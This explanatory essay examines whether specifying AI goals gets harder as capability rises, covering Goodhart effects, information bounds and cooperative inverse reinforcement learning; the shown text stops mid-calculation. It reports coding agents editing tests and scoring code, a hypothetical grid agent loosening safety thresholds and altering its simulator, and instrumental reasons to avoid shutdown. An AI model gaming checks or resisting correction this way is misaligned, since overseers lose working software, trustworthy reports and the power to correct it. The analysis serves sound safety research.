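# Does the difficulty of specifying AI goals depend on how capable AI becomes?

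## What is the argument, and where does capability enter it?

Specifying a goal for an AI system means stating what it should pursue, whether by writing code, supplying examples, rating its outputs or giving written instructions. According to one long-standing argument about AI risk, here called the alignment-difficulty argument, whatever people specify will miss part of what they want, and a capable enough system pursuing that goal will do serious harm. The argument's best-known statements come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both had in mind machines far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. The predicted harm therefore depends on the system being capable enough, and it isn't obvious whether greater capability makes the problem worse or better. A system that reasons better might find more ways to satisfy the letter of a goal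 without doing what people meant, but it might also work out what they meant.

### Making the tests pass

Suppose a programmer gives a faulty program to a coding agent (an AI system that can read files, edit them and run commands) and tells it to make all the tests pass. A test is a short script that runs part of the program and compares the output with an expected value. The programmer wants a program that colleagues can maintain and that works even on inputs no test covers, but has asked only for the tests to pass. Passing the tests is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want.

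Developers train coding agents on this proxy. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team builds training tasks for its Qwen models. The team takes a change that fixed a real fault in a public code repository, restores the code to its state before the fix, and produces a script that must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. The agent's reward is a single pass or fail. This reward doesn't always match what the developers intended, so a bad repair can pass and a good one can fail. A task description may depend on a private chat that the agent can't see. The tests may check something the description doesn't mention, and some expect a typing error as the correct output.

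Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective without doing what its designer intended. Here that could mean editing the tests, writing code that fits little beyond the visible tests, or finding the published fix and copying it. The Qwen Team reviewed the logs of one of its models on the training tasks and found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts and tampering with the evaluation scripts in about 8%. These percentages cover behaviours that could lead to a hack, whether or not they did. Attempts with tampering succeeded less often than attempts overall (41% against 60%), perhaps because agents tamper when a task is already going badly. Attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution succeeded 72% of the time.

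### Where a model's goals and reasoning come from

Developers train current models rather than entering goals into them directly. They begin with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The network picks up facts about the world and a good deal about what people want, but at this stage it is trained only to predict text.

When a model is trained on human ratings, raters compare its outputs and a separate network learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning (repeated trials with a numerical reward) then pushes the model towards outputs that this network scores highly. The proxy objective is now predicted approval. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how researchers used human feedback to train a claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to sit between the ball and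 the camera, where it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the human supervisors rewarded it.

Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests. And they let models use more computation to work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, credits these steps with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. These are gains in reasoning capability, meaning how hard and how long a problem a system can solve by working through intermediate steps. Because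 some of the training behind these gains rewards passing checks, models have become better at reasoning while also getting practice at satisfying a proxy, and it is hard to tell the effects of the two apart.

After specifying a goal, developers must still instil it, which means training the system so that the goal actually motivates it. Reinforcement learning does this indirectly, by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by METR, which evaluates advanced models, describes models that rewrote scoring code or retrieved the stored answer to a task. METR's scores gave these models no reward, so METR takes the behaviour as evidence of a habit from training, where such tricks did earn reward.

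### The premises

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended one thesis about which goals an intelligent system could have and another about what it would do to pursue them. Russell argued that the system's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, reproduced Russell's two points. The argument below combines Bostrom's and Russell's claims and states the steps they leave implicit. An asterisk marks each premise whose truth could change with reasoning capability.

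1. \* People will build systems that greatly exceed humans at choosing actions that achieve an objective.
2. \* The objective that people specify for such a system will omit or misstate some of what they want.
3. The system will act on the objective that its training gave it, and intelligence alone will not replace that objective with what people meant.
4. \* Strong optimisation of an objective that leaves out something people value will tend to sacrifice that thing.
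5. \* Almost whatever its objective, such a system will have reason to keep running, to keep its objective unchanged and to acquire resources.
6. \* People will fail to notice or correct the problem before the harm is serious.

If all six hold, serious harm is the likely result.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives a six-premise argument whose first premise concerns systems defined by their capabilities. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans using models of the world that represent the effects of gaining power over people. Every later premise is conditional on the first, so the argument does not apply if no system reaches that level.

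On premise 2, Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that designing machines around a fixed, known objective will become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications, because people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. The premise has an asterisk because a system that can infer the missing parts of an objective might help people state them.

Russell's reasoning for premise 4 is nearly mathematical. Suppose the situation has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them that raises the score. The coding agent's score depends on test results. Suppose it doesn't depend on memory use, readability or whether the program still requires a password. If removing the password check makes one more test pass,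 an agent that maximises passes will remove it. A weak agent may never find that trade. Whether an agent finds it depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the agent searches for and selects the options that score highest.

Premise 5 is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. An agent can't get the tests to pass if someone switches it off halfway, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own survival. Bostrom adds that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons, which is why the premise carries an asterisk. One critic, Sharadin, points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it is for an action to "promote" a goal, and asks whether philosophers' existing accounts can support it.

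Premise 6 depends on the oversight gap, the difference in ability between a system and whoever, or whatever, checks its work.

### Understanding, motivation and verification

Arguments over these premises often conflate three questions: whether the system understands what people want, whether it is motivated by what they want, and whether anyone can check the result.

The first factor is understanding. METR contrasts recent language models with an older system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and exploited its scoring. That system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. A current coding agent, by contrast, can explain if asked that the programmer wants working software and that deleting a failing test doesn't fix the code.

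It may delete the test anyway. METR found models that gamed a task and then, when asked, answered that their plan did not fit the user's intention. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can understand what a user wants without being motivated to do it, though METR acknowledges that the models may instead treat some evaluations as games where finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge.

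The same split between understanding and motivation explains a well-known exchange in which the two sides addressed different questions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that the machine may well be aware of the trouble but will give it no weight if the objective leaves it out. His reply, which is about motivation, works for any system that really does maximise a fixed objective. It is less clear whether a trained language model is such a system. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far networks of this general kind plan towards goals that they represent internally.

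Verification is a problem even for a system that understands what people want and cares about it. The Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, contrary to an old intuition in computing. This is partly because people often can't say everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The team built an automated judge to vet its training tasks and compared it with human labels. Across the versions tried, the judge's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 100 as perfect) was between 91 and 95 on whether an instruction was clear, and between 75 and 81 on whether the tests matched the instruction. Judging whether a measure captures an intention was the harder task, even for ordinary software faults that people had already fixed.

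### Harder, easier or no different

More capability could make goals harder to specify. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions with one learned model and scores those consequences with another. If the predictions improve while the scoring stays biased, the agent pursues the wrong thing more competently. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a formal version of this argument under stated conditions, though they grant that most reward hacking in the earlier literature is benign.

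Greater capability could also make goals easier to specify, if a capable system grasps the intention behind a clumsy instruction. There is some sign of this in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, where Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as their capability rose. Russell left the matter open. In a piece for Edge, an online forum, he acknowledged that nobody yet understood how much the harm from small errors in a machine's values grows as its decision-making improves. He also saw a reason for optimism there, because learning human values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

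Capability could also make no difference, and the orthogonality thesis is relevant to this possibility. Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and by a final goal something an agent pursues for its own sake. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis doesn't depend on that view. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way.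 Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, so it supports less than people sometimes infer from it. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice. Nor does it imply anything about which goals a particular training process tends to produce. The thesis is enough to refute the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't establish the full "no difference" claim that capability has no influence on which goals a system ends up with. It also concerns only motivation. Even if the thesis is true, a smarter agent could be far better at working out what the programmer meant, and far harder to check.

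### Plateau, slowdown, level and date

If capability does matter, it also matters whether it keeps rising. In a slowdown, gains continue at a lower rate, while a plateau is a lasting end to meaningful gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines the two, treating "slow or plateau" as one plausible course to 2030, alongside continuation at current rates and dramatic acceleration. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) separates them into two scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Stalls". The distinction matters for the alignment-difficulty argument because a slowdown only delays the point at which premise 1 becomes true, whereas a plateau can prevent it from ever becoming true if capability levels off low enough.

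Whether a plateau is low depends on how capable AI is when progress stalls, not on the date. In the OECD's stalled scenario, as the news outlet The Northlines summarises it, systems in 2030 quickly do a range of tasks that would take people hours, but they remain unreliable and depend on people for prompting, review and context. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise ties its slowest trajectory to a capability level, at which AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. But slow progress doesn't have to mean low capability, since progress could also slow after systems had surpassed people at most things. If gains stopped in 2028 with coding agents whose exploits no reviewer could spot, that plateau would be more dangerous than one in 2040 with agents whose exploits any reviewer could spot. The date mostly affects how long people have to prepare.

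The gap between proxy and intention would remain even if AI capabilities levelled off at a low level. For example, a coding agent that never improved again could still edit the tests it is meant to pass. In the passage that the FHI reproduced, Russell held that people will need to solve the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent systems, if those systems operate among humans.

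## Why might a better reasoner make goals harder to specify?

An agent that reasons better can think of more candidate repairs to a faulty program and predict more accurately which of them will pass the tests. If it aims at the test score, both abilities let it optimise that proxy harder. The danger is usually called Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law doesn't specify how much goes wrong or whether optimising harder makes things worse. Both depend on what kind of errors the measure has.

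### Picking the highest score

Suppose each candidate repair has a true value *V*, meaning how good the programmer would find it on full inspection, and a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error in the score. The agent picks the candidate with the highest *U* from among many. On this reading, Goodhart's law is an effect of selection. Picking the highest score favors positive errors as well as high value, so the chosen repair will usually be worse than its score suggests.

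Now let *V* and *X* be independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), each with mean zero, and with variances σ<sub>V</sub>² and σ<sub>X</sub>². Given a total score *u*, the probability density of the split into a value *v* and an error *u* − *v* is proportional to

exp( −*v*²/2σ<sub>V</sub>² − (*u* − *v*)²/2σ<sub>X</sub>² ).

The exponent is quadratic in *v*, so *V* given the score is itself normal, with its mean where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives *v*/σ<sub>V</sub>² = (*u* − *v*)/σ<sub>X</sub>², and therefore

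E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × σ<sub>V</sub>² / (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>X</sub>²).

The fraction on the right is positive and doesn't depend on *u*. If value and error vary equally, it is one half, so each extra point of score adds half a point of true value on average, however high the score already is.

If true value and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected true value of 1.8. Picking from 10,000 raises the expected true value to 2.7, and picking from a million raises it to 3.4. The gap between score and true value also grows, but in this case a more capable searcher is still more useful to the programmer, though less useful than its scores suggest. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general pattern, in which the expected gain in score from choosing among *N* candidates grows roughly as √(2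 ln *N*), and the share of that gain that reflects true value stays fixed unless someone improves the measure.

### When large errors are not rare enough

That result depends on how fast large errors become rare. Under a bell curve, they become rare so quickly that a very high score most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error. Other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are moderately large. So if the error has a heavy tail and the true value doesn't, a very high score probably comes from a very large error.

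*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about optimising an imperfect measure of value. It models optimisation as keeping only candidates whose score, the sum of true value and error, exceeds a threshold *t*. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected true value of the remaining candidates returns to the average before selection as *t* rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. The paper calls the first case "catastrophic Goodhart", though the name is stronger than the result. Selection becomes useless in that case, but under independence it can't become harmful, because a candidate with a higher true value is always at least as likely to clear the threshold.

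The same mathematics applies to a common safeguard. Developers who train a model on predicted human approval usually penalise it for drifting from the model they started with. They measure the drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in predicted approval is heavy-tailed, this penalty does not guarantee any gain in true value. A model can behave almost exactly as before, except that with a small probability *c*/*t* it produces an output scoring above *t*. This raises its average score by roughly *c*, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. The model can therefore reach a very high average score while providing no more true value than it did at the start. Training may not find such a policy, but the penalty alone does not rule it out.

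Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models (networks that predict human ratings), with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's ratings of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's ratings of random strings. The larger model's ratings of random strings were harder to interpret. A direct search for strings with inflated scores found only small gains. These results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only two small models. A light-tailed spread of scores suggests light-tailed errors without proving it, and any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

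A more serious doubt is whether error is independent of true value. If errors were light-tailed and independent of value, further optimisation should keep helping, yet earlier experiments had found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and value are related. For example, rewriting the tests instead of fixing the code both inflates a repair's score and leaves its true value low.

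The paper gives an example in which the errors look harmless. The true value *V* is normally distributed with variance 1. Candidates with *V* between −1 and 1 receive a rating error that averages zero and has variance 4, and all other candidates are rated exactly. A very high score then almost always belongs to a candidate in the noisy range who had a lucky error, because a candidate outside it would need a true value as high as the score, which is much rarer. The paper says the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises, but the limit is actually 1, because candidates at the top of the noisy range need the least luck. Even so, the gain from selection stops there. If the noisy range is instead −2 to −1, the limit is −1, so strong selection gives a worse result than the average candidate, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value.

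Maximising a score can lead to worse answers even when the score correlates with acceptability. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. Their acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The score puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and the rest on an irrelevant feature that the third answer triggers. Score and acceptability rise together across the model's usual output because the third answer is rare. Average acceptability is 0.74. A system that maximises the score always gives the third answer, so acceptability falls to 0.4.

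A better reasoner makes goals harder to specify mainly by finding options that a weaker one would rarely reach. Raters and test-writers are good at judging the kinds of output they are used to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that high scores reflect real quality early in training, but mostly reflect superficial features once optimisation has led the model to produce unfamiliar outputs.

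### Objectives that leave something out

A measure can also go wrong by leaving things out, as in Russell's argument about the variables an objective ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and people want more of each. The objective includes only *J* < *L* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

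Their example is a system that ranks content for users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. As the optimiser raises the first two, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. But the optimiser continues past this point, because revenue and engagement can still increase. It finishes with those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

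The floor at zero limits the damage in this version, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage has no limit under two conditions. Any sufficiently large change to the world, in whatever direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will then eventually push total value below any given level. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to meet the first condition. The result holds for every method of optimisation, so a cleverer algorithm would not prevent the loss.

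The model takes a rather pessimistic view of trade-offs. Once resources run out, improving one thing always makes something else worse, and the limits never move. In the real world, a capable agent might find an improvement that sacrifices nothing anyone values, or invent something that loosens the limits. The model can't represent these benefits, so it shows the harm from an incomplete objective without showing everything a better agent might contribute.

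Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that either of two changes to the set-up can restore the gains. The first is to have the agent leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a list of what the objective omits. The second is to have people revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources, interfere with the revisions, or change the world faster than people can react. The last condition becomes harder to satisfy as agents become more capable.

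### How much would a designer have to say?

These results show that flawed objectives can fail under pressure, but not how much information it would take to specify one that wouldn't. In the 2026 paper on catastrophe mentioned earlier, Marklund and colleagues try to measure this in bits. They study consequentialist objectives, which score an agent on the outcomes it produces, and contrast them with deontological objectives, which score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

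The designer in their model has a true reward function, which gives every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer conveys some information about this function, from which the agent gets a proxy reward function. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, or complete plan of behaviour. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The order matters because the designer has to settle the proxy before knowing which outcomes the environment will allow the agent to reach.

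Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. These changes reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch any single failure once they have identified it, but they claim that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

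The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. On the paper's account, this is useless but safe because serious damage takes competence. It leaves the designer with roughly the value they started from, which the paper calls the contemporary value. An uninformed reward function is a goal that also lacks this information, but the agent pursuing it knows the environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of a random network would do everything in its power to produce the images that the network happens to score highly, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. This typically brings the value down close to zero. A catastrophe is any result below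 a safety threshold somewhere between these two values.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*s* ‖ *b*).

Here *s* is the safety threshold. The baseline term *b* is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability *s* and the other with probability *b*:

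*D* = *s* log₂(*s*/*b*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*)).

The remaining term, *p*, is attainability, the probability that a capable agent trying to produce a given outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound uses the value of *p* for the most attainable outcome.

A simplified case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/*p* groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. A proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in one group doesn't help if a different group is attainable, so the proxy has to do well across all of them. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others. The designer therefore needs *D* bits for each group, or *D*/*p* bits in total.

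### Putting numbers into the bound

Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then *D* is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. Multiplied by a million, this comes to 2.3 million bits, roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than many a photograph takes up. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so a designer relying only on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is expensive but hardly impossible. (The bound is a minimum, so supplying 290 kilobytes wouldn't by itself make the objective safe. It only means that the theorem would no longer rule safety out.)

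A prohibitive amount takes far more extreme inputs. The table keeps the safety threshold at 0.5 and varies the other two.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Bits for each group | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 | 290 kilobytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a million | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | one in a billion | 165 | 21 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 | 1 million terabytes |
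| 2 to the power −1.6 × 10¹³ | one in a million | 8 × 10¹² | 1 million terabytes |

The baseline term enters only through its logarithm, so even a value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds just 165 bits. To reach a terabyte for each group, the baseline term would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

Marklund and colleagues describe a case similar to the last row. An outcome for the grid agent is an entire future history of observations, including every request, log and piece of incoming data. They suggest that specifying one such history might take terabytes. Any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering "perhaps millions or billions" of them, or millions or billions of terabytes in total. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

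The terabyte figure is the more doubtful of the two. Writing out a history in full may well take a terabyte, but the bound depends on the information needed to pick out some safe history. If half of all possible histories were safe, one bit would be enough, no matter how long each history was. For the information needed to approach a terabyte, safe histories must be almost unimaginably rare. In the paper's picture, nearly all outcomes are worth about zero and the good ones are isolated spikes. That is reasonable for arbitrary strings of sensor readings, since most such strings are noise.

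But the theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. Most random strings of readings could never come from a real electricity grid, whoever ran it. If safe histories are much more common among the strings a grid could produce than among all strings, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, and the information needed might be nearer to the top of the table than the bottom.

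### Four assumptions

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes looks the least realistic, since someone who learns that a blackout on Monday is bad can infer that a blackout on Tuesday is bad too. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters, with the same reward for every outcome in a cluster and independent rewards between clusters. The bound has the same form, but *p* now refers to the most attainable cluster. They argue that clustering hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or unattainable together, the cluster is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

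Much depends on that last step. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the cluster's chance is also one in a million, and the minimum stays at 290 kilobytes. If their chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the minimum drops to under four bits. Reality is presumably somewhere in between. "The grid keeps running safely" covers an enormous number of histories, and a capable agent that can't bring about one of them can often bring about another. The paper describes its clusters as an extreme case and leaves other forms of generalisation to future work, so how much generalisation would help is still unsettled.

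The designer must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues agree that this is clearly not the best approach, and they list three remedies: the designer can give feedback on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from the environment what the designer wants. An agent that learns preferences by interaction would need the answer only for situations that arise, not for every group in advance. The paper has no theorem on how far this lowers the burden. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions suggest that the benefit could be lost if the agent acts faster than people can respond or prevents them from changing its objective.

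The theorems also assume that the objective judges only outcomes. They don't cover objectives that judge actions, such as one that rewards the agent for acting as a careful engineer would and penalises it for touching the test files, whatever the result. Marklund and colleagues reply that the great promise of superintelligence lies in doing things that people don't know how to do. A designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but couldn't supply the right actions for it to imitate. A developer who avoids outcome-based objectives may therefore give up some of the most valuable uses. It seems possible to reward outcomes while adding rules about how to reach them, but a capable agent might then look for harmful actions that the rules don't mention.

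The last assumption is that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises the proxy. Current systems don't clearly fit this assumption. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly optimising any outcome-based objective when people use it. They leave open whether it might behave as if it were. In their abstract, they nonetheless present the results as applying to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". That may be true of the objectives, but the catastrophe also requires an agent that pursues the objective to the limit, which the theorem assumes.

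Maier, Maier and David (2025) make nearly the opposite point about training in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that a trained model almost never fully satisfies even the objective its developers gave it, because the network has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search for good parameters is imperfect. Even a perfect specification would therefore leave a gap between what the developer asked for and what the system does. Bigger networks and more computation should reduce the errors from limited capacity and imperfect search, but finite data will always leave some situations uncovered. This difficulty is with instilling a goal, and it would remain even if the information problem disappeared.

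### Between helpless and all-knowing

If a perfect optimiser is dangerous and a random policy is merely useless, something in between might be both safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues prove such a result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They penalise the agent for departing from the best uninformed policies as it pursues its proxy. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ rises the proxy counts for more. Their theorem states that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only other condition is that some of the uninformed policies are in fact sometimes better than others.

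In the proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward, with scaling factor *k*, plus independent random noise. The rate at which true value changes with λ, measured at λ = 0, is then *k* times the expected variance in true value among the starting policies. Both factors are positive, so a small enough push raises true value on average, even if the proxy is very noisy.

That is all the theorem establishes. The improvement could be tiny, and it comes from a proxy built for the purpose, which needn't resemble anything developers would write. The paper's curve climbs above the starting value and then falls into catastrophe, but the theorems fix only its slope at the left-hand edge and, given the assumptions behind the bound, its value when a fully informed agent maximises the proxy. They don't locate the peak or the point where the curve crosses the safety threshold, and they don't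 show that each gain in capability makes a safe objective harder to specify. The formula for the information bound has no term for capability, because the bound concerns only an agent that already knows everything about its environment. As agents approach that level of knowledge, difficulty might climb steadily, or stay low for a long time and then jump.

Maier and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of the gap between objective and intention, developers can't distinguish a harmless gap from one that turns harmful under strong optimisation, and can't find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument that nobody can currently locate the breaking point is persuasive. Their further claim, that the harmful case is plausibly the default, depends on the conditions for a good outcome being narrow,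 and nobody has established how often real systems meet them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a more modest lesson from the same mechanisms. It recommends that designers validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, since stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce true performance.

Optimisation pressure also differs from reasoning capability. Developers can keep λ low by holding a model close to its starting point or by ending training early, and Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. A plateau in reasoning might impose a similar limit without anyone choosing it, but it would help only if it came before the curve turned down. Even then, agents that had stopped improving could still apply more pressure to the same flawed objective if people gave them more computation and attempts.

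## Why might a better reasoner make goals easier to specify?

Marklund and colleagues' information bound sets a minimum on how much information a safe proxy must contain, but the designer doesn't have to supply all of it by hand. People have written a great deal about what they want, and a language model learns from much of it before anyone gives it a task. If the model can infer the rest of an intention from a short instruction, the designer only has to say enough to identify the intention.

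### The dumb superintelligence

In a 2023 public debate on AI risk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She found it implausible that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet fail to see that people would hate the way it was carrying out their request. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had earlier made the argument more fully, saying that a machine that misread one plain instruction so badly would misread much else, including facts it would need to be dangerous.

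A better reasoner may need less precise instructions because it can infer more of what they mean. To rewrite a large program without breaking it, for example, a coding agent has to infer what hundreds of badly named functions are for and what their users expect. It needs much the same skill to see that "make all the tests pass" doesn't mean "delete the tests", so it would be surprising if an agent that was excellent at such rewrites badly misunderstood the instruction.

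Mitchell's objection is persuasive as a claim about understanding. But it doesn't answer Russell's reply to Brooks, that a machine may know what trouble it causes and still disregard it. Mitchell would also need to show how the machine's understanding could become part of its objective.

### Filling in what the instruction leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known illustration of the difficulty of specifying goals in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, and he asks for her to be further from its centre. The device could do this by throwing her out. The user could add a condition for her health, and another for each mishap he thinks of, but the list has no obvious end. Adding a button for him to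 press if he regrets the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because a falling beam could kill him before he presses it. A human rescuer wouldn't need the list, because they would already know most of what the user left out.

A language model picks up something like the rescuer's knowledge from learning to predict text. Suppose a contractor in a story deletes the failing tests and sends the bill. To predict what comes next, the model has to represent what clients resent, and to predict it well, it also has to represent how the client's reaction would change if the tests were obsolete or the contractor had mentioned the deletion. A developer can then describe a proposed action to the model and ask whether the client would mind, instead of writing these distinctions down as rules.

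This works best for preferences that most people share. It helps less when two reasonable programmers would want different things, and the system then has to find out what its own programmer wants.

### Treating the goal as unknown

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) gave a formal treatment of that problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

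*R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and treats whatever the human does as evidence:

P(θ | *a*<sub>H</sub>) ∝ P(*a*<sub>H</sub> | θ) × P(θ).

The term P(*a*<sub>H</sub> | θ) is the robot's model of how a person who wanted θ would behave. A better model of people lets the robot learn more from each human action. Because the human and the robot share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot what they want, so the robot will ask questions when they are worth the trouble, without a rule telling it to.

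Suppose one of the programmer's failing tests expects a report in an old format. Either the programmer wants the old format and the code is wrong, or the format changed on purpose and the test is out of date. The agent thinks the first is 70% likely. The right repair is worth 10 to the programmer, and the wrong one is worth −20 because other programs break. A question costs 1 in lost time. Then

acting on the best guess: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

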